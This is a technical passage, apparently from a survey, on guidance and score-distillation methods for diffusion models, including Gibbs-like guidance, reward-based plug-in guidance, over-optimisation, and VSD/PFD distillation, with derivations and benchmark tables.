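### Gibbs-like guidance

Someone who does want q_w has to correct the guided score. Moufad and colleagues derive the term that is missing. The true score of the noised q_w is

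$$w\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c)+(1-w)\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)+(w-1)\,\nabla R_w(x_t),$$

$$R_w(x_t)=\frac{1}{w-1}\log\int p(x_0\mid x_t,c)^w\,p(x_0\mid x_t)^{1-w}\,dx_0.$$

R_w is a Rényi divergence, which is related to KL divergence. It measures how much the condition changes the model's distribution over clean images given x_t. Its gradient counteracts the excessive concentration that guidance causes. In the Gaussian case with w = 3 and s = 1, the missing term is x/6, which reduces the pull toward zero from x/1.2 to the correct x/1.5.

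Computing R_w for an image is as hard as computing the exact correction. However, Moufad and colleagues prove that its gradient shrinks in proportion to σ² at low noise. Ordinary guidance is therefore nearly correct there, and their method uses strong guidance only in that range:

1. Generate an image with the conditional model, using no guidance or only a little.
2. Add noise up to a moderate level σ*.
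3. Denoise with guidance at scale w.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

Moufad and colleagues call this Gibbs-like guidance, after Gibbs sampling, which also alternates between random updates. If step 3 used the exact score, each round would leave q_w unchanged, and repeated rounds would converge to it under suitable conditions. Using ordinary guidance there makes the limit differ slightly from q_w, but the difference disappears as σ* goes to zero.

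In the Gaussian case, a smaller σ* gives a limit closer to the desired variance, but the rounds converge more slowly. At w = 3 the desired variance is 0.5, and one pass of deterministic guidance gives 0.25. The rounds start from the conditional variance of 1 and converge to 0.39 with σ* = 1 and to 0.46 with σ* = 0.5. After two rounds, the variance is 0.44 with σ* = 1 and still 0.69 with σ* = 0.5.

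On 512 × 512 ImageNet images, Moufad and colleagues used two rounds, with σ* = 2 for the small EDM2 model and σ* = 1 for the large one. All three methods below took 32 steps:

| Guidance | FID, small | DINOv2 distance, small | FID, large | DINOv2 distance, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.30 | 88.7 | 1.81 | 56.8 |
| Middle noise levels only | 1.71 | 80.8 | 1.50 | 40.1 |
| Gibbs-like | 1.78 | 75.4 | 1.48 | 42.9 |

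Gibbs-like guidance clearly beats constant guidance and performs about as well as guiding only at middle noise levels, which acts over much the same range. With the total number of steps fixed, using more than two rounds made both scores worse because each round had fewer steps. On a text-to-audio model, one round after mildly guided initial sampling lowered the Fréchet distance for audio from 1.78 to 1.61.

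These scores compare the output with real data, whose distribution is p(x | c), so they do not test whether the samples follow q_w. An exact sampler for q_w could well score worse. Two rounds may also fail to reach q_w when the class has distinct subgroups. In the earlier pneumonia example, raising w from 1 to 2 should reduce the share of mild cases from 34 to 20 percent. If mild and severe cases separate at noise levels above σ*, adding noise up to σ* rarely turns one into the other, so the share stays close to 34 percent. Particle methods, which reweight many candidates, can in principle also correct such proportions.

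## Guidance by losses and rewards computed on the predicted clean image

Guidance by a label needs a network that has learned from noisy images, either a separate classifier or the diffusion model itself. Many networks that would be useful for steering have seen only clean images. Examples are face recognisers, aesthetic scorers and the hospital's model of how legible radiologists will find an X-ray. Their outputs mean little on a half-denoised image. The usual workaround is to score the predicted clean image x̂_0, which the diffusion model supplies at every step anyway, and differentiate the result with respect to the noisy image:

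$$\nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big).$$

The sampler adds a multiple of this gradient to its step. This plug-in guidance needs no training and works with any differentiable reward r.

### From image restoration to any reward

Chung and colleagues introduced diffusion posterior sampling (DPS, 2023) to restore damaged images. Suppose the hospital has a blurred X-ray y = A(x_0) + noise, where A is a known blur. The natural reward is the log-likelihood of y, which is −‖y − A(x̂_0)‖² divided by twice the noise variance. In practice, DPS divides the guidance step by the remaining error ‖y − A(x̂_0)‖, so the step does not weaken as the error shrinks. The user tunes the guidance strength by hand instead of deriving it from the noise variance, and this alone means the samples may not follow p(x | y).

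Universal guidance and FreeDoM (both 2023) replaced the measurement error with losses from networks that recognise faces, segment scenes or compare styles. Both also add noise back after a guided step and repeat the step, so that the diffusion model can correct errors the guidance introduced. MPGD (2024) applies the loss gradient directly to the predicted clean image, which avoids backpropagating through the diffusion network.

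Ye and colleagues combined these methods in a single framework, TFG (2024), whose core is this loop:

```
x = pure noise
for t = T, ..., 1:
    for i = 1, ..., R:
        x0_hat = predicted clean image from x at level t
        g = gradient of r(x0_hat) with respect to x
        repeat K times:
            x0_hat = x0_hat + mu * (gradient of r at x0_hat)
        x_next = ordinary sampling step to level t-1, using x0_hat
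        x_next = x_next + rho * g
        if i < R:
            x = x_next with noise added back up to level t
    x = x_next
return x
```

| Method | Repeats R | Edits to the clean prediction K | Push on the noisy image ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 1 | 0 | yes |
| FreeDoM | several, at some noise levels | 0 | yes |
| MPGD | 1 | 1 or more | no |
| Universal guidance | several | several | yes |

TFG can also average the reward over small random perturbations of x̂_0. Ye and colleagues searched for good settings for each task and improved on earlier methods by an average of 8.5 percent over 16 tasks. Such a search aims for high scores on the chosen measures rather than for samples that follow a specified q.

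Computing the gradient g takes a lot of compute, because it requires backpropagating through the reward model, the image decoder and the whole diffusion network at every step. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) avoids most of this computation. It changes the attention inside one late block of the network to lower the reward, then extrapolates away from the resulting prediction, as classifier-free guidance does with the unconditional one. This makes the backward pass through the generator more than six times faster. On the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2-klein model, PickScore, a network's estimate of human preference, was 22.89 without guidance, 23.03 with DPS, 24.21 with FreeDoM and 25.29 with RadAG. But RadAG still raises the reward of x̂_0, so it relies on the same approximation as the other methods.

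### The reward of an average

For the target p(x) exp(r(x)), the exact correction is ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0)) | x_t], which averages exp(r(x_0)) over all the clean images that x_t might become. Plug-in guidance instead computes the reward of the average clean image, which is blurry and may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

With unscaled noise of standard deviation σ, both corrections have a simple form:

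$$\text{plug-in: }\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t]\,\nabla r(\hat x_0),\qquad \text{exact: }\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\big(\mathbb E_r[x_0\mid x_t]-\hat x_0\big),$$

where E_r weights each completion by exp(r). The two agree if the completions are Gaussian and the reward is linear over their range. The covariance comes from differentiating through the diffusion network, and it confines the push to directions in which the completions actually vary. MPGD gives up this information in exchange for speed.

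Suppose the base distribution is the earlier one, with two modes at −2 and 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the reward is r(x) = −(x² − 4)². The reward is symmetric about 0, so the target keeps the 50-to-50 split and only narrows each mode, to a standard deviation of about 0.17. At high noise the predicted clean value is near 0, so the plug-in weight is exp(−16), or about 10⁻⁷, whereas the true average of exp(r) over the completions, which lie around −2 and 2, is about one third.

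The sampler uses only the gradient of the weight's logarithm, so an error of a constant factor in the weight would do no harm, but the gradient is wrong too. At σ = 2 and x = 1, where the predicted clean value is 0.88, plug-in guidance pushes outward with a strength of 8.8, while the exact correction is about 0.005. The base score there is −0.03, so the push overwhelms the diffusion model's own prediction when almost no correction is needed.

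The error persists after the sample has settled into a mode. Near x = 2, the reward is close to −16(x − 2)², the log-likelihood of a measurement with noise variance 1/32. Chung and colleagues designed DPS for this kind of measurement, and here the sampling equations can be solved in closed form. The target's standard deviation in this mode is about 0.167, but plug-in guidance gives 0.125 with the random sampler and only 0.009 with the deterministic one. The plug-in treats x̂_0 as certain, so it applies the measurement at full strength at every noise level. The deterministic sampler adds no noise to counteract this, so its samples in each mode lie close to the single best point.

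Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling*, cite an upper bound on the plug-in error from the DPS paper and a lower bound from a later paper by Yang and colleagues. The reasoning behind such bounds is short. If exp(r) changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[e^{r(x_0)}\mid x_t]-e^{r(\hat x_0)}\,\big|\;\le\;L\;\mathbb E\big[\|x_0-\hat x_0\|\,\big|\,x_t\big].$$

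In the example, L is 3.7 and the completions at high noise lie about 2 away from their average, so the bound is about 7.5. This is uninformative because exp(r) always lies between 0 and 1. The bound becomes informative only late in sampling, when the completions are close together, and it never covers the gradient. For a linear measurement A, the average squared error of the completions exceeds the squared error of their average by exactly the total variance of A(x_0), so the two are equal only when A(x_0) is the same for all the completions.

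Shen and colleagues (2024) identified two further weaknesses of plug-in guidance compared with guidance by a classifier trained on noisy images. Training on noise smooths a classifier, whereas an off-the-shelf network keeps sharp gradients, and following them can raise the reward without visibly improving the image. They also proved that plug-in guidance converges more slowly, which helps explain why FreeDoM and universal guidance repeat their steps. They address these problems by averaging the gradient over randomly altered copies of x̂_0 and adapting the step size to the remaining loss.

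### Averaging over several completions

One fix is to score several plausible clean images instead of one. Loss-guided diffusion (2023) draws them from a Gaussian centred on x̂_0. In the example, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives an average weight of about 0.11 at high noise, which is within a factor of about three of the true value, although many of the draws fall in the empty region between the modes.

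Drawing completions from the diffusion model itself removes that error, but the estimated correction is still biased. The exact correction is the gradient of an average divided by the average, and a ratio of two estimates is biased even when each estimate is unbiased. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi et al., 2026) shows that the bias can be large for DOIT's estimator, which multiplies each completion's weight exp(r) by the gradient of that completion's log-probability. With a single completion, for example, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the reward has no effect on the guidance.

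Takakura and colleagues avoid the ratio by changing the correction. They add

$$\lambda\,\nabla\,\mathbb E[r(x_0)\mid x_t]$$

to the score, where λ sets the strength. This is the direction that most improves the expected final reward for a given local KL cost. It needs only a plain average of rewards, so even a few exact completions give an unbiased estimate, and the reward need not be differentiable. In practice, fast approximate samplers supply the completions and bring back some bias.

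For small λ, this correction agrees with the exact one because log E[exp(λr)] is close to λE[r]. For larger λ, it gives a different distribution. Takakura and colleagues therefore add a regularised version with extra random noise and a stronger base score. They prove that this version approaches the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the base as λ grows, under conditions that include a concave objective and noisy distributions that mix well.

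Both versions were tested on a distribution with modes at −3 and 3, with a reward of 10 for positive values and 0 otherwise, so almost all of the target's mass is around the right-hand mode. The estimated exact correction sometimes missed that mode. Steepest guidance reached it but distorted its shape, and the regularised version came close to the target.

The image results concern reward more than distribution. For one prompt, a portrait of a golden-yellow lion, with 32 images per method, these were the mean values of ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences:

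| Model | No guidance | DOIT | Selection among candidates | Steepest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.39 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.66 |

Takakura and colleagues could not measure KL divergence on images, so when they steered toward blue images, they instead used ImageReward to check whether the images still matched the prompt. The regularised version balanced blueness and prompt match better.

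### Keeping the noise at a plausible length

A large plug-in step can also move a sample outside the range of inputs on which the diffusion network was trained. Spherical methods limit the step by using the fact that high-dimensional Gaussian noise has a nearly constant length. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so noise of standard deviation σ_t has a length of about 443σ_t, which varies by only about 0.7σ_t between draws. A noise vector with a clearly different length suggests that the sample has left the training range.

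DSG (Yang et al., 2024) replaces the random noise in a sampling step with the reward gradient, rescaled to the noise's typical length. Zhang and colleagues use a milder form, which mixes the gradient with random noise, to join short video clips into long robot plans. Their loss penalises disagreement between neighbouring clips' predicted clean frames where the clips meet.

*DiffRGD* (Liao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an ordinary random step, μ_t + σ_t r u, where μ_t is the mean of the step, r the random length and u the random direction. It keeps r and rotates u toward a lower loss. Each of three inner updates computes the gradient, removes the part that would change the length, takes a descent step, and rescales the result to the original length.

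Liao and colleagues describe this constraint as preserving the Gaussian distribution of the noise. It preserves the length, but Gaussian noise also has a uniformly random direction, and the optimisation removes that randomness by design. The loss is still computed on x̂_0, so the constraint limits the damage from the plug-in error without removing it.

The limit is useful in practice. When Liao and colleagues guided face images toward a given layout, they measured how well the layouts overlapped (1 is perfect) and recorded FID:

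| Method and strength | Overlap | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DSG, 0.1 | 0.76 | 110.0 |
| DSG, 0.3 | 0.93 | 248.8 |
| DiffRGD, 10 | 0.74 | 80.7 |
| DiffRGD, 100 | 0.86 | 108.3 |

DiffRGD also did best at filling in faces with 70 percent of their pixels missing. Its PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, was 34.0, against 30.4 for DPS and 31.0 for DSG. At removing motion blur, it scored 25.8, behind DSG at 26.8 and ADMMDiff, an optimisation-based method, at 27.3.

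PSNR does not reliably measure whether restored images follow p(x | y). The image that minimises expected squared error is the average of all plausible restorations. A random sample from p(x | y) has exactly twice that error, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels, so a method can raise its PSNR by producing less varied images.

### Moving the target slowly

The repairs so far try to improve the correction. *Slowly Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Bu and colleagues, 2026) changes the sampler so that an imperfect correction matters less. It uses a sequence of densities

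$$\pi_t(x)\;\propto\;p_t(x)\,\exp\!\big(r_t(x)\big),$$

where r_t can be any smooth function that equals the reward at zero noise. These densities are generally not noised versions of one clean distribution. That was the trouble with classifier-free guidance at w above 1, because a denoising sampler relies on the link between noise levels. Langevin dynamics does not. It moves toward whichever density's score it receives, so it can follow the sequence to the tilted distribution if the sequence changes slowly enough.

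The plug-in reward r(x̂_0(x_t)) is one possible choice of r_t, since it becomes exact as the noise vanishes. A poor choice in the middle of the run then doesn't change the final target, but it may slow sampling considerably, because the sampler has to undo the effect of a badly chosen sequence on the sample.

Nitanda and colleagues' preferred version also moves the samples along with the base model's own denoising flow. Without guidance, it then follows the base model exactly at any speed, and the slowdown only has to absorb the effect of the reward. If the run takes ρ times as long, the final KL divergence from the target is at most of order

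$$e^{-c\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{start}}+\frac{\mathcal A}{\rho}.$$

The constant c reflects how quickly Langevin dynamics mixes during the run, and 𝒜 measures how much of the target's movement the base flow does not supply. At low noise, Langevin dynamics mixes extremely slowly between well-separated modes, so most of the contraction has to come from the early, noisy part of the run. For the basic version with finite steps, halving the KL divergence takes roughly eight times as many steps.

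These guarantees assume exact scores. In two-dimensional tests with two and eight Gaussian modes, the divergence from the target fell as the run slowed down, while DOIT stayed far from it with the same amount of computation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the published images look more stable than those from two related methods, but Nitanda and colleagues present them as illustrations and don't measure their distribution.

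### When the reward rises and the images get worse

Even a perfect sampler can produce bad images if the reward is flawed. A legibility network might give its highest scores to X-rays with extreme contrast, and with a small enough α the tilted distribution itself would consist of such images. Plug-in guidance also pushes samples further than the tilt requires. Both problems lead to reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while quality or variety falls.

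*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) compares several methods that steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward a higher aesthetic score. The values below are relative to the unguided model, which scores 1 on every metric. CMMD is MMD computed on CLIP features, and here both FID and CMMD measure the distance from the unguided model's images.

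| Method | Reward | FID | CMMD | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPGD | 1.15 | 1.08 | 2.33 | 0.990 |
| FreeDoM | 1.27 | 1.18 | 3.14 | 0.983 |
| Universal guidance | 1.26 | 1.74 | 3.67 | 0.968 |
| UniCoDe | 1.61 | 1.03 | 3.12 | 1.003 |

Guidance should move samples some distance from the base distribution, because the target differs from it. But universal guidance moved further than FreeDoM on both measures without reaching a higher reward, so at least part of its movement was wasted. UniCoDe, Goyal and colleagues' own method, combines gradients with selection among four parallel samples. It reached a much higher reward than FreeDoM at about the same CMMD.

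A reward not used for guidance can also reveal the problem. In Jeon and Kim's tests on the 4-billion-parameter model, FreeDoM raised the aesthetic score from 5.29 to 6.15, but ImageReward fell from 1.07 to 1.03. The larger model showed the same pattern. RadAG reached a higher aesthetic score, 6.52, and ImageReward rose slightly to 1.11, so raising a reward does not always worsen other qualities.

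Over-optimisation is especially severe when a method optimises the noise. Direct noise optimisation (DNO) generates an image, differentiates its reward with respect to all the noise used during generation, adjusts the noise and repeats. It scores finished images, so it has no plug-in error, but it can produce very unusual outputs. When the reward favoured darkness, it produced almost black images in which the requested white cat had disappeared.

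Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that keeping the optimised noise z close to the original noise z_0 does not prevent this, because small changes in noise can produce very different images. They penalise a change in the image distribution instead, using a surrogate for the KL divergence:

$$-r(x_0)+\beta\,\mathbb E\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\Big),$$

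where s is the diffusion model's score. A real KL divergence can't be negative, but this difference can, so the penalty may reward noise that merely leads through regions with large scores. Zhai and colleagues leave the tightness of the approximation to future work.

MIRA nevertheless stayed much closer to the base model. After 50 rounds of optimisation with 100 sampling steps each, its CMMD from 900 base images was 0.063, against 0.281 for DNO. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3 percent of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a separate study on the stronger SDXL, the figure was only 55.8 percent. With equal running time and the aesthetic reward, MIRA won only 38 percent of comparisons against DAS, which resamples several candidates by reward. A low CMMD doesn't show that MIRA samples from the tilted distribution, since unguided images would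 have an even lower CMMD.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SwiftExplorer*, address the loss of variety. Their method is an add-on for plug-in guidance:

1. It perturbs the noisy image in several random ways, guides each copy and keeps the one with the highest reward.
2. If the reward has improved, it carries the same perturbation into the next step. Otherwise, it draws new ones.
3. As the image becomes cleaner, it reduces the perturbations and penalises large changes more heavily. A small pre-trained network judges how clean the image is.
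4. It discards guidance that fails to raise the reward and stops guiding once the gains level off.

Yan and colleagues added this to DyMO, an existing guidance method, and steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 by PickScore. LPIPS here measures how different the generated images look from one another:

| Method | PickScore | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 20.48 | 0.654 | – |
| DyMO | 22.79 | 0.627 | 90.6 |
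| DyMO with SwiftExplorer | 22.91 | 0.654 | 71.4 |

Running time also fell by 17 percent, mainly because guidance stopped early. Variety returned to the base model's level, but an average difference between images doesn't measure whether each kind of image appears as often as the target requires. The gain in variety did not carry over to Stable Diffusion 3, where LPIPS was 0.645 without guidance, 0.636 with plain reward gradients and 0.614 with SwiftExplorer.

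## Score distillation

Score distillation uses gradient descent to optimise an image, a 3D scene or the weights of another generator. The frozen diffusion model only evaluates the current result and supplies a gradient. The method is often listed with guidance methods, although it does not alter the denoising process. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used it to make 3D objects from text. 3D training data are too scarce to train a 3D diffusion model as capable as the image models, but software can render a 3D scene as an ordinary image from any angle, which an image model can then evaluate.

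### The DreamFusion update

Write ψ for the parameters to optimise and g(ψ) for the image they produce. For a plain image, g(ψ) = ψ. For a 3D scene, g renders the scene from a random camera position. Each update has four steps:

1. Render the image x = g(ψ).
2. Draw a noise level t and noise ε, and add the noise to x to get x_t.
3. Use the frozen model to predict the noise in x_t, given the prompt c.
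4. Subtract ε from the prediction and push the difference back through the renderer to ψ.

With step size η and a weight ω(t) for each noise level, this is

$$\psi\;\leftarrow\;\psi-\eta\,\omega(t)\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big]\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial\psi}.$$

Score distillation uses the gradient of the squared prediction error, the loss used to train the diffusion model, but omits the network's Jacobian ∂ε_θ/∂x_t. Poole and colleagues tried keeping the Jacobian and did not get realistic images, even when they optimised pixels directly. The Jacobian requires backpropagation through the whole diffusion network and is poorly conditioned at low noise. Omitting it made the update faster to compute and more effective.

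The shortened update follows the gradient of a different objective:

$$\mathbb E_t\left[\omega(t)\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathcal N\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x,\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)I\big)\,\Big\|\,p_t(\cdot\mid c)\Big)\right].$$

The first distribution in this KL divergence is only Gaussian noise around a single image x. Its entropy depends on t and not on x, so the divergence can fall only if x moves to where its noisy copies are more probable under the model. Subtracting ε makes individual updates less erratic without changing their average, because ε has mean zero. The identity assumes that the network's output is the exact score of p_t, which is not true at DreamFusion's guidance scale of about 100.

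DreamFusion took about an hour and a half and 15,000 updates per object. The objects match their prompts well. A CLIP network picked the right caption for a rendering from a set of alternatives 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent for real photographs. But Poole and colleagues found that different random seeds produced nearly the same object, and that the method often oversaturates and oversmooths images.

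### Why the spread collapses

Suppose the target is a standard Gaussian in one dimension and every update uses the noise level at which ᾱ_t = 1/2, so that half the variance of x_t comes from the signal. The noisy distribution is then also a standard Gaussian, its score is −x_t, and the exact noise prediction is x_t/√2. Averaged over ε, the prediction error is x/2. A step of size 1 therefore moves each sample x to x/2, and after ten steps less than a thousandth of the original spread is left.

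In practice, updates use random draws of ε instead of the average, so the samples keep jittering. In this example, the jitter leaves a variance of η/(4 − η), which is 1/3 for a step size of η = 1 but only 0.0025 for η = 0.01. This remaining spread depends on the optimiser's settings, not on the target.

In high dimensions, the point that score distillation collapses to doesn't resemble a typical sample. Samples from a high-dimensional standard Gaussian nearly all have about the same nonzero length, but the most probable point is the zero vector, which has no detail. Real images are not Gaussian, but a similar effect may partly explain why score distillation gives such smooth results.

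Ramanan and Rajagopalan (2026), in *Probability-Flow Distillation*, prove that the problem is not specific to Gaussians. They start with samples that already follow the target exactly and apply the update to all of them. Up to a choice of weight, a full step replaces each sample with the predicted clean image x̂_0 computed from its noisy copy. Averaging preserves the mean, but the law of total covariance gives

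$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat x_0)=\mathrm{Cov}(x_0)-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)\big].$$

The last term is positive at every noise level above zero, so the covariance shrinks. The target distribution is therefore not a fixed point of the update, and even samples drawn exactly from it contract. The update contains the target's score but no information about where the other samples are, so nothing keeps the samples apart.

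It is less clear where the samples end up. Ramanan and Rajagopalan conclude that each one moves to a local maximum of the target density, but they prove convergence to the mode only for Gaussians, where adding noise leaves the peak in place. In *Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking*, Thamizharasan, Chatzis and colleagues (2025) found optima in regions of two-dimensional data where the target has little probability, which they call "phantom modes". The earlier example with modes at −2 and 2 suggests that both can happen. If every update uses noise of standard deviation σ = 1, the method's optima are at about ±1.74, close to the modes. At σ = 2, the only optimum is at 0, where the density is about 1,500 times lower than at either mode. DreamFusion mixes nearly all noise levels, so the outcome depends on how much weight the high ones get.

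### Accounting for the other samples

Variational score distillation (VSD), from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *ProlificDreamer*, adds the missing information. It optimises several scenes at once and treats them as samples from a distribution q̂. A second network ε_φ learns to predict the noise in noisy renderings of the current scenes, which gives an estimate of the score of q̂_t. The update then replaces the random noise ε with this network's prediction:

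$$\psi_i\;\leftarrow\;\psi_i-\eta\,\omega(t)\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,c)\big]\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial\psi_i}.$$

The second network is usually a LoRA adapter on the frozen model, and its training alternates with the updates to the scenes.

In the Gaussian example, if the current samples have mean zero and variance v, the average VSD step changes x by

$$-\frac{x}{2}\cdot\frac{v-1}{v+1}.$$

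Variational score distillation (VSD) moves samples inward when they are too spread out and outward when they are too concentrated, and it stops moving them when their variance v reaches the correct value of 1. One DreamFusion step starting from the target distribution reduces v to 1/4, and VSD would then push every sample outward by 30 percent.

More generally, the bracket is proportional to ∇ log q̂_t − ∇ log p_t, so the update follows the exact correction that would turn the current distribution into the model's. Wang and colleagues prove that the noisy distributions agree at any positive noise level only if the clean ones do, so the objective's optimum is the distribution that the frozen model's scores describe. Matching the hospital's X-rays would still require adding the correction from p to q to those scores, and VSD does not provide that correction.

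The theory describes a large population of samples, but Wang and colleagues used one to four scenes in most of their 3D experiments because each scene took several hours on an A100 graphics card. Four scenes can't represent a 90-to-10 split. With a single scene and a known camera position, the exact score of q̂_t is that of Gaussian noise around one image, and VSD reduces to DreamFusion's update. Any improvement over DreamFusion with one scene must therefore come from the second network's imperfect fit. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to that network's ability to generalise and its use of the prompt.

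VSD did somewhat better than DreamFusion's update in practice. Wang and colleagues compared renderings of 100 objects with images from the diffusion model's ordinary sampler and got an FID of 107.0 for single-scene VSD, against 118.9 for DreamFusion's update. They also generated plain images for 1,000 COCO captions and compared them with real photographs. The FID was 90.1 for DreamFusion's update, 68.0 for VSD with four images per prompt, 66.7 for VSD with eight, and 47.9 for ordinary sampling. On plain images, VSD therefore closed about half of the gap between DreamFusion's update and ordinary sampling.

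### Consistent noise

Lukoianov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2024), in *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM*, trace DreamFusion's blurriness to its random noise. They rewrite DDIM, the standard deterministic sampler, as a sequence of predicted clean images. With σ_t = √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t), a step from level t down to level s becomes

$$\hat x_0(x_s)=\hat x_0(x_t)-\sigma_s\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_s,s,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big].$$

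DDIM's update has the same form as DreamFusion's, except that DDIM subtracts the noise it predicted at the previous step, while DreamFusion subtracts new random noise. For a 2D image, storing the previous prediction reproduces DDIM exactly. This doesn't work for a 3D scene, because each camera position gives a different image and all the images have to fit one object.

Score distillation via inversion (SDI), by Lukoianov and colleagues, instead recovers suitable noise from the current rendering. It runs DDIM backward from the rendering up to level t, with the prompt as input, and uses the resulting noise in the update. This restores much of the missing detail at an ordinary guidance scale of 7.5, without a second network.

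SDI does not restore the full spread. Ramanan and Rajagopalan analysed an idealised version in which the backward run follows the exact score of the current samples. For a Gaussian target, the samples converge to a Gaussian with the right mean but too small a variance. If the target has standard deviation 1 and the noise ranges from 0 to 1, their formula gives a final standard deviation of about 0.63. This is consistent with the equivalence with DDIM, because that equivalence holds for a single pass from high noise to low, while the analysis averages over all noise levels at every update and continues until the samples stop moving.

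The same analysis explains why SDI needs a negative guidance scale during the backward run. That run should follow the score of the current renderings, and the frozen model's prediction without a prompt is a rough substitute for that score. Because the renderings do not yet match the prompt, guidance should push the run away from it.

The remaining contraction comes from the predicted clean image, which is an average over possible images. Ramanan and Rajagopalan note that computing it amounts to a single large step of the deterministic sampler, from level t to zero. With many small steps instead, the target becomes a fixed point, because once the samples follow the target, the run up to level t and the run back down cancel exactly. But this requires a second run from every noise level.

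Probability-flow distillation (PFD) avoids the second run by dropping a Jacobian from the resulting gradient, much as DreamFusion did. It follows each sample x_0 along the deterministic path to high noise, using a learned score for the current samples, and adds up the score differences on the way:

$$\frac{dx_0}{d\tau}=\int_0^1 \omega(t)\,\big[\nabla\log p_t(x_t)-\nabla\log\hat q_t(x_t)\big]\,dt,$$

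where τ is optimisation time. This is the same score difference as in VSD, but PFD evaluates it along a fixed path instead of at randomly noised copies. The target is again a fixed point because the difference vanishes there. For Gaussians with equal variance in every direction, Ramanan and Rajagopalan also prove that PFD always converges to the target, and that it does so faster than VSD unless the variance is already correct.

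They compared all four methods using a diffusion model of celebrity faces, with 10,000 images per method, and on 3D objects for 22 prompts. The first column below gives the limiting standard deviation for the one-dimensional Gaussian target, with the idealised version of SDI:

| Method | Spread (target 1) | FID, faces | CMMD, faces | ImageReward, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion's update | 0 | 236.8 | 6.53 | −1.15 |
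| SDI | 0.63 | 108.8 | 3.29 | −0.26 |
| VSD | 1 | 16.6 | 0.106 | 0.68 |
| PFD | 1 | 16.9 | 0.106 | 0.89 |

The face results agree with the theory. DreamFusion's update produced nearly identical faces, SDI produced varied but blurry ones, and VSD and PFD produced varied and detailed ones. VSD and PFD also had better FIDs than the model's ordinary sampler, whose best was 24.4 with 50 steps. They optimised 2,500 faces at a time, far more than is feasible in 3D. The 3D scores measure how appealing the renderings are and how well they fit the prompt, not whether the objects follow the right distribution.

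The proportions of well-separated groups may be hard to correct even with thousands of samples. If only the proportions are wrong, the score difference is close to zero at low noise, as in the two-mode example. Only updates at higher noise levels can then move samples between groups. ProlificDreamer restricts most of its updates to the lower half of the noise range to sharpen detail, so its late updates can do little to correct the proportions.

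### Seeking modes deliberately

Sometimes a user wants one good image and does not need the whole distribution. Thamizharasan and colleagues argue that DreamFusion's update is unreliable even for this purpose, because of its phantom modes. Their alternative adapts mean shift, a standard method for finding peaks in data. It repeatedly moves x to a weighted average of the target's samples, where nearby samples count more:

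$$x'=\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[G_\lambda(x-y)\,y\big]}{\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[G_\lambda(x-y)\big]}.$$

G_λ is a Gaussian kernel of width λ. The step from x to x′ points where the target density, blurred by this kernel, rises fastest. The step is zero at the peaks of the blurred density, which gives the method a clear stopping point.

Most samples from the diffusion model would be too far from x to contribute to the average. Thamizharasan and colleagues therefore pull samples toward x during sampling and use only one sample per update. The diffusion sampler does run here, with a modified score, but only to supply the gradient for the optimisation. Adding the kernel's gradient to the score at every noise level is also an approximation, for the same reason as in classifier-free guidance.

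In a two-dimensional test with an exact denoiser, mean-shift distillation had 0.92 precision and 0.33 recall, compared with 0.97 and 0.93 for DDIM and 0.08 and 0.03 for DreamFusion's update. Mean-shift distillation's points mostly landed in the right places but covered only a third of the target. A mode-seeking method that works correctly should behave this way, but the low coverage makes it unsuitable for matching a reference distribution.

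VSD scored only 0.05 for precision and 0.02 for recall in the same test, although Ramanan and Rajagopalan found that it matched their synthetic targets. VSD depends on how closely its second network tracks the samples as they change, so differences in how that network was trained may explain why the two results differ.

### Training a new generator

A generator that turns random noise z into an image can represent a whole distribution with one set of parameters, its weights. Distribution matching distillation (DMD), from *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023), trains such a generator to produce images in one step instead of the many steps the diffusion model takes. DMD adds noise to the generator's images and runs two denoisers on them, the frozen diffusion model and a second model trained on the generator's output. It then uses the difference between their predictions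 to update the generator.

DMD uses VSD's score difference, with a generator in place of the separate scenes. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) writes the objective as KL(q̂_t ‖ p_t), weighted and summed over noise levels. Here q̂ is the distribution of the generator's outputs, so DMD does compare distributions. Related methods measure the difference in other ways, and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists several that minimise the squared difference between the scores.

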